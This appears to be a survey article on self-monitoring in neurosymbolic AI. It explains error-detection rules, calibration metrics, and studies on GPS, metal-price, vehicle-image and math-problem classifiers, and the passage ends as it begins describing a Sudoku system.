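# Meta-cognitive monitoring and trustworthiness testing in neurosymbolic systems

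## What it means for a hybrid system to monitor its own reasoning

Neurosymbolic systems are AI systems that combine a neural network with a component that reasons over explicit symbols and rules. The network extracts information from raw input such as photographs or sentences, and the symbolic component uses that information to draw conclusions that a person can follow step by step. Such a system can apply its rules correctly and still give a wrong answer if the network extracted the wrong information. This problem motivates interest in metacognitive monitoring, in which a system assesses the quality of its own processing as it runs, and metacognitive control, in which it uses that assessment to change what it does. It might try again, pass the case to a person or a slower program, or decline to answer. Both terms come from psychology, where metacognition roughly means thinking about one's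 own thinking.

### One pipeline and four places where it breaks

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified driving task to explain how symbols in these systems get their meaning. A neural network, the concept extractor, takes a dashcam image and returns a probability for each of three concepts. Concepts are human-readable intermediate facts, here "red light", "pedestrian" and "green light", and for one image the extractor might return 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. An inference layer then applies the knowledge, meaning the rules that link concepts to answers. The only rule in this task is that the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

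If the layer reasons with probabilities, it finds the probability of "stop" by adding up the probabilities of every combination of concepts under which the rule requires a stop. A quicker way is to subtract the probability of "go" from 1. The rule permits "go" only when there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. If the concepts are independent, that has a probability of (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, so "stop" has a probability of 0.92.

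Recognition can fail. In fog, the extractor might give a real red light a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. The same calculation then gives "stop" a probability of 0.28, so the car drives on.

A concept can also have the wrong meaning, which is harder to notice. Developers usually train these systems only on the final answers because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. This training does not force the "red light" output to respond only to red lights. A network that also turns this output on for pedestrians will still stop in all the right places. Researchers call this fault a reasoning shortcut.

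The rules themselves can also be incomplete. This rule includes only two reasons to stop, so the system outputs "go" when a fallen tree blocks the road, however good the camera and the network are.

When the input is natural language, a language model often translates it into logic, and mistranslation is another source of error. Suppose a handbook says a car may go only if the light is green, and the model writes "if the light is green, the car may go". From this rule, a solver will validly prove that a car at a green light may go even when a pedestrian is in its path, although the handbook's rule does not imply this.

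Some neurosymbolic architectures guarantee that their answers never break the rules, which Marconato and colleagues count among the main benefits of the approach. This guarantee is valuable in high-stakes uses, but it covers only the fit between the extracted concepts and the answer. All four faults leave that fit intact, so detecting them requires examining the processing itself.

### Levels, monitoring, control and cues

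Much of the vocabulary for describing how a system monitors its own reasoning comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a psychology paper on how people manage their own memory. *Metamemory* splits cognition into an object level, which remembers or solves problems, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level, while control carries information down and can start, continue or end an activity. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking gives no information about the other end, so control needs monitoring as a separate channel. The relationship is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta level.

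In the driving system, the extractor and the inference layer make up the object level. A meta level would be any component that receives information about how well those two are working and can intervene, for instance by requesting another camera frame.

Nelson and Narens treated introspection as an optics researcher treats a telescope, as an imperfect instrument whose distortions should be measured. These distortions can be large. In one of their experiments, students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they then recalled 49% of the items. Their faulty judgments still determined when they stopped studying, so monitoring can affect behaviour even when it is inaccurate.

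A cue, or signal that an output may be wrong, often triggers monitoring. People have several cues, such as a feeling that an answer is right. These feelings are quick but can mislead. According to the metacognition entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), people who reason in a hurry take the ease with which an answer comes as a sign that it is correct.

Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, sorts the cues that AI researchers have built into four kinds:

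- Error detectors are models that predict when another model is wrong. In one Sudoku system, a network picks out the cells that look wrong and a symbolic solver fills them in again. Detectors that react to inputs unlike the training data belong here too.
- Alternative models do the same task as the main one. One group trained many of them and then learned rules about which model's disagreement points to an error in the main model.
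- Critique models are common around language models. They return written feedback, which the first model can use to revise its answer. The critic in a system called Critic-V learned from reasoning by GPT-4o that its developers had deliberately degraded.
- Consistency checks compare a symbolic output with requirements that people wrote, or with rules learned from the training data about which labels go together.

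Each kind of monitor can miss some of the pipeline's four faults. An error detector trained on enough misread images may well catch the error caused by fog. A consistency check cannot catch the fallen-tree error, because it relies on the faulty rule itself. Alternative models trained on the same images and answers could all learn the same wrong meaning for "red light", and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring.

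*Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader scheme for the kinds of failure that metacognition is supposed to address. It is called TRAP, for transparency, reasoning, adaptation and perception, and each category has a real example. A chatbot with no way to check its facts falsely accused a professor of sexual harassment (transparency). A robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman for 20 feet (reasoning). Game-playing models need retraining after slight changes to their environment (adaptation). A robot in South Korea mistook a man for a box and crushed him (perception). The scheme's notation represents the ordinary system as a function *f* and metacognition as an extra function *g*, which may explain what *f* did, feed into *f*, or choose another function to handle the input instead.

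### What counts as self-monitoring

TRAP's criteria are broad, and many things inside a software system look like self-monitoring. A workable test is whether the system produces, at run time, a signal about its own processing that can change the outcome.

The driving system might log every probability and every rule it applied. That log is a record of its own processing, but it changes nothing if nobody opens it until after a crash. Nelson and Narens included this case in their diagram as a "spylike mechanism", which has information about the system but no control over it. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) excludes ordinary log analysis from its review of metacognitive software for much the same reason, but makes an exception for self-healing programs, which act on their own records.

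An explanation alone also fails the test. The message "stopping for a red light" informs the passenger but doesn't affect whether the car stops. It may also be false, because a system whose red-light concept responds to pedestrians will give this explanation even when there is no red light. The explanation would pass the test if another component checked it against, say, a map of traffic lights and requested help when the two didn't match.

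Confidence scores are a less clear case. The 0.92 above is a probability about the road. Whether it is also information about the system depends on how well it tracks the system's successes and failures. Shakarian accepts uncertainty estimates as a form of error detector. Even so, a score that the program only prints is no better than a line in the log. If a score under 0.95 makes the car slow down, it counts as monitoring. This link between the score and the system's behavior is often missing. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) notes that research on generative AI tends to treat monitoring as an endpoint. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI agents, notes that models may carry signals about their own reliability and still not use them to choose what to do.

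Whether a hybrid system with an outside verifier monitors its own reasoning depends on whether the verifier counts as part of the system. Suppose a logic solver checks each answer from a language model against a rulebook and sends the failures back for another attempt. The check is external to the language model, but the user deals with one product that catches some of its own mistakes. Since hybrid systems consist of separate parts anyway, it seems natural to count the solver as part of the system. Shakarian does so when he lists verifiers among the consistency checks, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* gives neurosymbolic verification as a practical example of monitoring joined to control. If an auditor runs the same solver over last month's answers, the check is still useful, but the auditor is doing the monitoring rather than the system.

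The test also rules out a popular way of building neurosymbolic systems, in which developers use the rules only during training, to penalize outputs that break them. Wei and colleagues argue that this is not metacognition because the rules then work like any other term that influences training. The system no longer uses the rules at run time, so nothing flags an output that breaks them.

Not everyone would draw the boundary here. Nolte and colleagues require the system to have a self-model and use it in dealing with itself, although they let statistics of the system's behaviour count as one. In *Position*, Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026) require a metacognitive system to decide where to use its computing effort, as well as monitor itself and correct errors. They express this as minimising the sum of the task errors, the resources used by the processing the system chooses for each input,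 and the overhead of the controller that does the choosing. The controller is worthwhile if it saves more resources on easy inputs than it uses. On this view, a pipeline that generates an answer and then verifies it every time is an alternative to metacognition, although it qualifies under the run-time test. The disagreement is mostly about efficiency. For someone who wants to know whether a system catches its errors, checking every input is as good as checking selectively, but it uses more resources. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues are right, though, that a moving car may lack the time to check every input.

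*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition of metacognition in research on language models, where researchers often use the word loosely for any loop in which a model reflects on its output and revises it.

The OECS describes an older version of this dispute among psychologists. One camp holds that uncertainty counts as metacognitive only if the mind represents it in a judgment about itself. The other accepts feelings that work as feedback without such a judgment. Critics of the second view ask why keeping one's balance, which also relies on unconscious feedback, should not count as metacognition. The reply is that metacognition assesses the quality of information, as in remembering or categorising, and that metacognitive feelings are conscious. The consciousness criterion does not help classify software, but the information criterion also applies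 to machines. It is a reason to require a signal about the system's own processing, which rules out thermostats.

### Measuring a monitor

A monitor that passes the test may still perform poorly. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 images, and the monitor flags 80 images as errors, 60 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 60 out of 80 or 0.75. Recall is the share of errors that the monitor flags, 60 out of 100 or 0.6.

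Whether the flag helps depends on how the system responds to it, which neither number measures. Suppose the system responds to every flag by switching to its next-best label, and the new label is right for 15 of the 60 real errors. The switch also makes the 20 falsely flagged answers wrong, so the number of correct answers falls from 900 to 895. Shakarian cites a theorem showing that very accurate error detection need not make the corrected output more accurate, at least when correction means relabelling. He also cites a system for mathematics problems whose cue had a precision of only 0.488, so just over half of its alarms were false, yet the system reached an accuracy of 0.877. That system responds to a flag by requesting corrections from a more powerful language model. A needless request uses some computation but need not spoil a right answer. He therefore thinks it best to judge cues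 inside the system that uses them.

For systems that state a confidence, the usual measure is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 of them are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to answers at many levels of confidence. It sorts them into groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

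ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

If another 100 answers are given at 60% confidence and 60 are again right, the gap in the new group is zero, so the ECE for all 200 answers is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0 = 0.15.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration does not. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, three right answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones with confidences of 0.7 and 0.3 make six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 200 answers above have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because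 the system is right 60% of the time at either level of confidence.

Liu and colleagues distinguish metacognitive calibration from metacognitive sensitivity, and a system can have one without the other. A system that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. If a system instead assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its confidence separates them perfectly, but it is far too confident in the wrong ones.

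When a system can decline to answer, which is called abstention, its error rate means little without its answer rate, the share of questions it answers, because a system that declines every question makes no errors. Suppose a system would get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and it declines 30, including 15 of those 20. Its answer rate is 70%, and it makes 5 errors in 70 answers, or about 7%. If it had declined 30 questions at random, it would on average have made 14 errors in 70 answers, which is still 20%. The improvement therefore comes entirely from how well it chose which questions to decline.

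### A thin literature

Until recently, little neurosymbolic research addressed metacognition. Colelough and Regli (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, searched five databases for neurosymbolic work from 2020 to 2024 and found 1,428 papers. Removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts left 392, a requirement for public code cut these to 167, and a full reading cut them to 158. Of these, 5% (eight papers) covered metacognition, 28% covered explainability and trustworthiness, and 63% covered learning and inference. The metacognition papers were included only because Colelough and Regli waived the code requirement for that category, having found no public code for any paper in it.

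In another way, the figure is probably too low. The papers described under metacognition mostly connect language models to cognitive architectures, which are programs modelled on the human mind. A paper that presented an error flag for a classifier but never used the word "metacognition" would likely have been placed in a different category.

Cognitive architectures have a longer record of self-monitoring, but the evaluations are weak. Nolte and colleagues reviewed 101 reports on some 35 architectures that store traces of their own past reasoning and use them to improve. They found quantitative tests comparing the same system with and without this technique for only six architectures (about 17%), five of which did better with it. In a tutoring system built on the CARINA architecture, for example, 98% of the resources retrieved were valid with memory tracing and 71% without. The exception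 was ACT-R, one of the best-known architectures. On a problem-solving task, it generally did worse with the technique and gained only when the experimenters randomised or shrank the problems.

No study compared one architecture's technique with another's, so nobody can tell which works best. The settings were close to toy problems, such as tending plants on a ten-by-ten board. Nolte and colleagues found only one real-world experiment, in which a robot played games about as complex as tic-tac-toe.

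Researchers cannot always test a monitor by comparing the system's performance with the monitor on and off. SCADS, a program that models how children learn to add, discovers new strategies by inspecting the traces of its earlier sums. Without the traces it would probably not learn at all, so comparing the two versions would reveal little about the value of self-monitoring. A monitor added to a finished classifier is much easier to test, because the classifier still works when the monitor is off.

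## Learned rules that flag a classifier's errors

Developers can add error detecting and correcting rules (EDCR) to a finished classifier to monitor it. The rules need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work on a model whose weights developers cannot see. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for software that infers from GPS records whether someone was walking, cycling, driving or taking a bus or train. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) restated the method in terms of probability and proved some limits on what it can achieve. Paulo Shakarian co-wrote both papers and every study below that applies EDCR, so the evidence comes from one group and its collaborators.

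### Conditions and rules

A metacognitive condition is a yes-or-no fact about an input, a sensor or a model that may correlate with errors. Some conditions come from domain knowledge. For example, a movement classified as walking is suspicious if it is faster than any walk in the training data. Other conditions come from the classifier's additional outputs or from different models that do the same task.

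Shakarian and colleagues use the example of a model that labels cars with a make (Ford, Toyota or Dodge) and a country (US or Japan). Suppose it labels one car both "toyota" and "us". A detection rule for this case is:

error in "toyota" ← the model predicts "toyota" AND the model predicts "us"

The arrow means that the left side follows from the right. A detection rule can include several conditions joined by "or", in which case any one of them is enough to flag the label. A correction rule has the same ingredients but ends in a new label:

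the label should be "dodge" ← the model predicts "toyota" AND the model predicts "us"

The original method first detects suspect labels and replaces them with "unknown". Only the inputs flagged in this step can then receive new labels. A system that stops after detection therefore abstains on the flagged inputs.

People write the candidate conditions, and an algorithm learns from data which ones indicate errors for each class. Someone who knows that a car cannot be both American and Japanese could write that contradiction as a condition. Otherwise, the algorithm may learn that the labels "toyota" and "us" do not go together, and the resulting rule also serves as a readable constraint on the labels.

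### Learning the rules from data

The algorithm of Xi and colleagues handles one class at a time. It takes examples with known answers, often the classifier's training data, and counts the wrong and correct predictions each condition would flag. Flagging correct predictions lowers recall, so the developer sets a limit, ε, on the fall in recall. If the classifier predicts a class N times with precision P and recall R, the rule may flag at most ε × N × P ÷ R correct predictions. For 100 predictions with a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.70 and an ε of 0.07, the rule may flag at most 8 correct predictions.

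The algorithm discards every condition that would exceed this budget on its own. From the rest, it picks the condition that flags the most errors, then repeatedly adds the one that flags the most further errors within the budget, until no more fit. This greedy approach works reasonably well because conditions overlap, so each one tends to add less the later it is chosen. This property, called submodularity, guarantees a limit on how far greedy methods can fall short of the best choice.

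Correction rules need a separate pass. For each pair of a predicted label and a condition, such as "predicted toyota, condition us", the algorithm calculates how often the true label is, say, "dodge", and calls this share the pair's confidence. It drops any pair whose confidence does not exceed the model's existing precision on "dodge", then applies the same test to the finished rule.

Learning rules from the classifier's own training data may provide too few errors to learn from, because classifiers usually make fewer mistakes, and perhaps different ones, on examples they have already seen. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022), a paper from outside this line of work, also learned readable rules that predict a model's errors, but used a separate development set. It held out a tenth of that set to check that the rules had not merely fitted the examples.

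### What a flag does to precision and recall

Suppose the car model predicts "toyota" 100 times and is right 80 times. A condition flags 20 of these predictions, of which 12 are wrong and 8 are right. If the system removes the flagged labels, 80 predictions remain and 72 of them are right, so precision rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

The precision theorem of Shakarian and colleagues gives this gain for any condition:

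gain in precision = (flagged share ÷ unflagged share) × (error rate among flagged predictions − error rate among all predictions)

Here that is (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.10. The flagged group has a precision of 0.40, which is 0.40 below the overall figure, so its 20 predictions include 8 fewer correct ones than 20 average predictions would. The other 80 must therefore include 8 more correct ones than average, which puts their precision 8 ÷ 80 = 0.10 above the overall figure.

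It follows that removing flagged labels raises precision exactly when the flagged predictions are wrong more often than the model's predictions in general. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition "error detecting" if removing the labels it flags raises precision or leaves it unchanged. Their proof does not assume that conditions are independent of each other or of the errors, which they rarely are. But the standard is low. In this example, a condition would pass even if only 21% of the predictions it flagged were wrong, although nearly four in five of its flags would then remove a right answer.

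Recall can only stay the same or fall, because detection removes labels and adds none. The loss comes entirely from the right predictions among the flagged ones:

loss in recall = share of flagged predictions that are right × flagged share × (recall ÷ precision)

If the car model's recall was 0.70, it falls by 0.4 × 0.2 × (0.70 ÷ 0.80) = 0.07, to 0.63. The 80 correct predictions covered 70% of all the real Toyotas, so losing 8 of those predictions removes a tenth of that 70%.

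Researchers often combine precision and recall in the F1 score, their harmonic mean. In this example, F1 falls from 0.747 to 0.741, so the monitor does not improve the classifier by that measure. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong label is than a missing one.

An error-detecting condition cannot be more common among all predictions than among the wrong ones. In the example, the condition holds for 20% of all predictions and 60% of the wrong ones (12 of 20). Before building a rule from such a condition, an analyst can therefore use the errors alone to find an upper limit on the share of predictions it will flag.

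### Why correcting is harder than detecting

Now suppose the system relabels all 20 flagged cars as Dodges. Eight are really Toyotas. Of the other 12, say 7 are Dodges and 5 are Fords. If the model had already predicted "dodge" for 100 other cars and was right about 80, it now has 120 Dodge predictions, 87 of them correct. The precision of "dodge" falls from 0.80 to 0.725.

This is an instance of the theorem on relabelling, which states that a label's precision falls if the label is right less often for the relabelled cases than for the cases that already had it. The proof assumes that none of the relabelled cases already had the new label. A weak detection rule makes this fall in precision hard to avoid. Even if all 12 misidentified cars had been Dodges, the new label would have been right for only 60% of the relabelled cars, and precision would still have fallen, to 92 out of 120, or 0.77.

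The theorem concerns the precision of the label that receives the new cases, not the number of right answers overall. In the best case above, relabelling makes 8 right answers wrong and corrects 12 wrong ones, so the system gets 4 more cars right even though the precision of "dodge" falls. In the case with 7 Dodges, it gets one fewer right. Relabelling improves overall accuracy only if the new label is right more often than the old one among the flagged cases.

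Correcting a flagged label can also be difficult, because it requires evidence for a particular alternative, not just evidence against the original label. Shakarian and colleagues explain informally that a well-trained model has usually given each input the most probable label already. A condition may pick out a group of cases in which this label is right only 40% of the time, which is a good reason to suspect it. But if the runner-up is right only 35% of the time in the same group, the suspect label is still the best guess.

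The difficulty is smaller with only two classes, because ruling out one label leaves only the other. If a detection rule is right more than half the time, swapping the labels it flags improves overall accuracy, although precision may still fall for the class that receives the relabeled examples.

### GPS tracks, metal prices and vehicle photographs

The first study already showed the gap between detection and correction. Xi and colleagues used GeoLife GPS tracks covering five travel modes. Some earlier work had split single journeys between the training and test data, which makes a model look better than it is, so they kept each journey in one set. They tested three models: a convolutional neural network (CNN); LRCN, which combines a CNN with a memory for sequences; and LRCNa, a variant with an attention mechanism. The conditions were the speed check and the output of one extra classifier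 per travel mode, trained to recognise only that mode.

| Model | Share of flags that were correct | Share of errors flagged | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCNa | 99.9% | 94.1% | 75.1% | 76.3% |
| LRCN | 99.6% | 78.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| CNN | 98.7% | 98.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

The rules found nearly all the CNN's errors with hardly any false alarms, yet its accuracy did not change. The explanation about runners-up does not fit this result well. If both experiments used the same predictions, only about 1% of the flagged labels were right, so replacing them could have introduced almost no new errors. With four other modes to choose from, always picking the most common true one would have fixed about a quarter of the flagged errors. The algorithm's safeguard is a more likely obstacle. It rejects a correction whose confidence is below the existing precision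 of the new class, even when the label it would replace is almost certainly wrong. This protects the precision of each class but can prevent gains in overall accuracy.

Correction was more likely to work on metal prices. In *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach*, Lee, Ngu and colleagues (2024) predicted whether the next day's price of cobalt, copper, magnesium or nickel would be a spike, which they defined as a price more than two standard deviations from its 20-day average. They trained 32 kinds of neural network on the first 60% of each metal's prices from 2020 to 2023 and tested them on the rest. One network was the main model, and the others supplied the conditions for the rules that corrected it. A typical rule changed the main model's "no spike" to "spike" when a specific other network predicted a spike.

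For cobalt, the rules raised the recall of the main model with the highest F1 from 0.65 to 0.85 and lowered its precision slightly, from 0.82 to 0.80. Its F1 rose by 13.24%. The best F1 also rose by more than 10% for magnesium and nickel, but only by 1.43% for copper. The rules did little for models that predicted very few spikes. One cobalt network had a precision of 0.94 but found only 19% of the spikes, and the rules left its results unchanged.

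These results fit the theory, because a wrong "no spike" has only one possible correction. The other networks helped by detecting spikes that the main one missed. Lee and colleagues compared the result only with single networks, so it is unclear whether the learned rules beat a simple vote among all 32.

Detected errors have uses besides relabelling. In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) studied images with a coarse and a fine label, such as "tank" and "T-72", without giving the algorithm the hierarchy that links them. They used 9,444 photographs of military vehicles and parts of two public collections, ImageNet (50 classes) and OpenImages (36 classes). The rules' conditions were the main model's label at the other level, the labels of a weaker model, and yes-or-no classifiers for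 single classes.

Kricheli and colleagues also changed what the learning algorithm optimises. The original maximises a class's precision after error detection, but a rule can do well at that and still miss many errors. Their version maximises the F1 score of the error flags. On the OpenImages subset, this raised error F1 from 46% to 66%, just ahead of a neural network trained to spot errors (64%). The gain over the original algorithm was 5 percentage points on the ImageNet subset and about half a point on the military photographs, and the neural error detector came last on both.

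They then extracted the constraints from the rules and retrained the image model with a penalty for breaking them. Fine-label accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.4% on the military photographs, from 57.7% to 60.1% on OpenImages and from 85.8% to 86.3% on ImageNet. The share of images with contradictory labels fell on all three datasets, most clearly on OpenImages, from 3.0% to 1.7%. Retraining can succeed where relabelling fails because the model learns from the pixels again, with an added training signal for distinguishing the classes. But rules used only in training do not monitor the system at run time.

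In another experiment, Kricheli and colleagues replaced the labels of some fine classes in the training data with wrong labels. Error detection and constraint recovery both got gradually worse as they removed more classes.

### Handing flagged answers to a stronger model

*Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) applies detection rules to language models that turn word problems into equations. Its system, EDCIM, first has Phi-3 Mini, a small model that runs on local hardware, write the equations ten times. Some of the rules' conditions measure how complicated the equations are, for example by counting the equations or the additions in them. Others measure how much the ten attempts disagree. A separate check tests whether a symbolic solver can solve the equations.

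If anything raises a flag, EDCIM sends the problem and the equations to a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, with a description of what looks wrong. For example, the message might be that there are too many equations, with a suggestion to reduce them. The solver then computes the final answer. All these models are now old and current ones solve such problems easily, so EDCIM is interesting mainly for how detection and correction interact.

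Shakarian uses EDCIM's results on DRAW-1K, a set of 1,000 algebra problems, as an example of an imprecise cue that still helped. The detector flagged 38.3% of the problems with a precision of 48.8%, and accuracy rose from 75.2% for Phi-3 alone to 87.7%. False alarms did little harm because GPT-4o usually kept Phi-3's correct answers. In a run with a different ε, it kept 92.5% of them and fixed 75.7% of the wrong ones.

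These rates account for the result almost exactly. Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3 gets about 752 right. The detector flags 383 answers, of which about 187 are wrong and 196 are right. GPT-4o then corrects about 142 of the wrong answers and replaces about 15 of the right ones with wrong ones, which gives 879 right answers, or 87.9%. In the car example, by contrast, every right answer that was relabelled became wrong.

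The new information GPT-4o brings also matters. When Phi-3 corrected its own flagged answers on DRAW-1K, accuracy was 78.8%, below the 81.9% from a simple vote among its solvable attempts. On GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, self-correction beat the vote by 66.2% to 61.7%, but using GPT-4o as the corrector raised accuracy to 74.4%.

GPT-4o, the stronger model, scored 91.6% on DRAW-1K when it handled every problem, compared with 85.7% for EDCIM in the main comparison. EDCIM's advantage is cost, because it used GPT-4o for only 36% of the problems. When Yang and colleagues simulated a perfect error detector by using the true answers to flag only the wrong ones, the system called GPT-4o for 24.8% of the problems and scored 93.4%, higher than GPT-4o alone.

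The comparison of detectors leaves it unclear how much the learned rules help. On DRAW-1K, checking only whether the solver could handle the equations gave 86.1% accuracy and flagged 13% of the problems. Adding the learned rules nearly tripled the number of flagged problems but slightly lowered accuracy, to 85.7%. On GSM-8K, the rules raised accuracy from 69.5% to 74.4% while roughly doubling the number of flagged problems. Flagging more problems leads to more calls to GPT-4o, which tends to raise accuracy, so a fair test would compare the rules with a detector that flags the same number of problems at random.

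### Several models in unfamiliar weather

Another way to bring in new information is to use several models. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, trained six object detectors on simulated aerial images of a city, each in a single condition: rain, snow, fog, dust, falling maple leaves or clear weather. They tested the detectors on finding pedestrians, vehicles, construction and nature in 15 sets of images with mixed weather.

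Each detector has its own error detection rules, learned from its own training data. The system first removes the predictions that these rules flag, then uses abduction to decide which of the remaining predictions to accept. The constraint is that one object cannot belong to two classes. Each possible explanation is a combination of statements such as "the fog model is reliable when it predicts a vehicle". The system looks for the combination that keeps the most labels while the rate of contradictions stays under a set limit. If it did not aim to keep labels, it could avoid every contradiction by rejecting every prediction.

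An exact search solves this as an integer program, which is an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. A faster search builds the combination greedily. If an object still has several labels, the system keeps the one from the most confident detector.

The exact method had the highest F1 on all 15 test sets. On average, it improved on the best single detector by 13.6% in F1 and 16.6% in accuracy. F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on one set with fairly simple weather, but only from 0.18 to 0.21 on the hardest set, where the system remained close to useless. Leiva and colleagues also helped the method by using the objects' true positions to work out which detections belonged together. Those positions would not be available in the field, for example to a drone over an unfamiliar city.

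Majority voting did badly in that study, with an F1 of 0.05 on the hardest set, which may have made abduction look better than it is. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer detectors and several kinds of vote. The best vote took the most common label among the models that detected the object and broke ties by confidence. It scored an average F1 of 0.636, against 0.632 for exact abduction and 0.55 for the best single detector. On ordinary data, most of the gain seems to come from using several models, however the system combines them.

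Abduction did better when the errors were coordinated. The researchers simulated an attacker who makes three of the six detectors report the same wrong class. When the attack affected 90% of the objects, exact abduction had an F1 of 0.42 and the best vote had 0.35. They also tested real drone images, with one detector for colour and one for infrared. The two detectors hardly ever disagreed about a label, so abduction had little to resolve and tied with voting at 0.672, just below the infrared detector alone at 0.680.

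### Do any conditions keep working when the data change?

A monitor is most useful where the classifier is least reliable, often in environments unlike its training data. Shakarian and colleagues therefore call a condition "distribution invariant" for a set of environments if it is error detecting in every one of them. They suggest, by argument rather than experiment, that such conditions may be more common than one would expect, and give contradictions between labels and the configuration of the sensor as examples.

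The argument is partly right for contradictions. If a model labels a car both American and Japanese, at least one label is wrong, whatever the city or weather. But an EDCR rule flags a particular label, and logic alone is not enough to tell which one is wrong.

Suppose the car model is used in a new city where something in the background often triggers the "us" output. It predicts "toyota" 100 times and is right 60 times. In 40 of these cases it also predicts "us", and 30 of those cars really are Toyotas. The flagged "toyota" predictions are therefore right 75% of the time, compared with 60% for all "toyota" predictions, and removing them would lower precision from 0.60 to 0.50. The two labels still contradict each other, but the contradiction is now evidence against "us" instead of "toyota". Invariance therefore guarantees only that at least one label in the pair is wrong, and which one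 is more likely to be wrong can change with the setting.

A condition whose flags stay equally accurate can still stop helping if the model's overall error rate rises, because removing flagged predictions improves precision only when they are wrong more often than predictions overall. In the earlier example, 60% of the flagged predictions were wrong, compared with 20% of all predictions. If the overall error rate rose above 60% in new surroundings, removing the flagged labels would lower precision. Shakarian and colleagues propose using this relationship to estimate how much the model can deteriorate before a condition stops helping. However, the estimate assumes that the accuracy of the flags stays roughly constant, which is uncertain in new surroundings.

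The experiments offer some indirect support. Xi and colleagues trained their GPS models without any walking or driving data, then tested them on all five modes. Rules learned from the same incomplete data improved accuracy by 6.4% to 8.5% across models, which they attribute to detection. When they added 20% of the samples of the missing modes to the data used to learn the rules, the improvement grew to 17–18%. The metal-price rules also worked on dates later than those in the data used to learn them. But both studies measured whole sets of rules, and a set can succeed even if some of its conditions have become harmful. EDCIM provides no evidence either way because its conditions were learned separately for each collection of problems.

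Handwritten conditions look less promising in the 2026 study by Leiva and colleagues. One condition checked whether a supposed pedestrian was standing on the street, which requires a map of the street in every image. Another compared an object's size with the usual size for its class. Such maps and reliable sizes may not exist in a new environment, so a condition can become unusable before anyone can test whether it still indicates errors.

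As a replacement, they measured how typical each detection looks to the model that made it. They took the model's internal numerical descriptions of its training detections, grouped them into three clusters per class, and calculated a new detection's distance from the centre of every cluster. A small classifier turns these distances into a probability of error, and a rule flags the detection if that probability is high enough. Across the 15 weather sets, these error detectors had an average precision of 0.74 but a recall of only 0.19, so their alarms were mostly correct but they missed about four in five errors. A condition can therefore keep working under the definition and still miss most errors.

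The choice of conditions also made little difference to the final result. On one test set, the hand-written conditions alone flagged 4,921 detections and the distance-based ones alone flagged 3,347, with only 405 in common. Yet the F1 scores after abduction differed by less than 0.002 on each set compared. The researchers conclude that the distance-based conditions are as good as the hand-written ones, but it may also be that neither kind matters much once six models are available. Running the same search without the error rules would help decide between these explanations.

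A direct test of invariance would fix each rule on the original data, then apply it to labelled samples from several new environments chosen in advance. For every model, class and condition, it would compare the error rate among flagged predictions with the overall error rate in each environment. Averaging across environments would not be enough, because the definition requires the condition to hold in all of them. The weather images already have the necessary labels, but they are simulated, so the test would also need real changes of place, season and camera.

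Such a test would also need many flagged predictions. If 12 out of 20 flagged predictions are wrong, the true error rate among flagged predictions could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. That is enough evidence that the condition works when the model's overall error rate is 20%. If the overall rate has risen to 45% in a new city, the same result would leave it unclear whether the condition still helps.

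## Deciding when a symbolic solver should take over

Flagging a classifier's label as possibly wrong gives little help in finding the right one. When a task's rules are strict enough to determine the answer, a symbolic solver can work out the correction. The monitor then has to determine which parts of a problem should go to the solver, and when. Researchers often study this with Sudoku, where every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. A filled grid is quick to check, even though solving the puzzle can take a long search.

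### Marking doubtful cells

Cornelio, Stuehmer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Where and When to Reason in Neuro-Symbolic Inference*, presented a system called Neural Attention for Symbolic Reasoning (NASR). It starts from a picture of a partly filled board and works in three steps:

1. A neural network fills in the whole grid.
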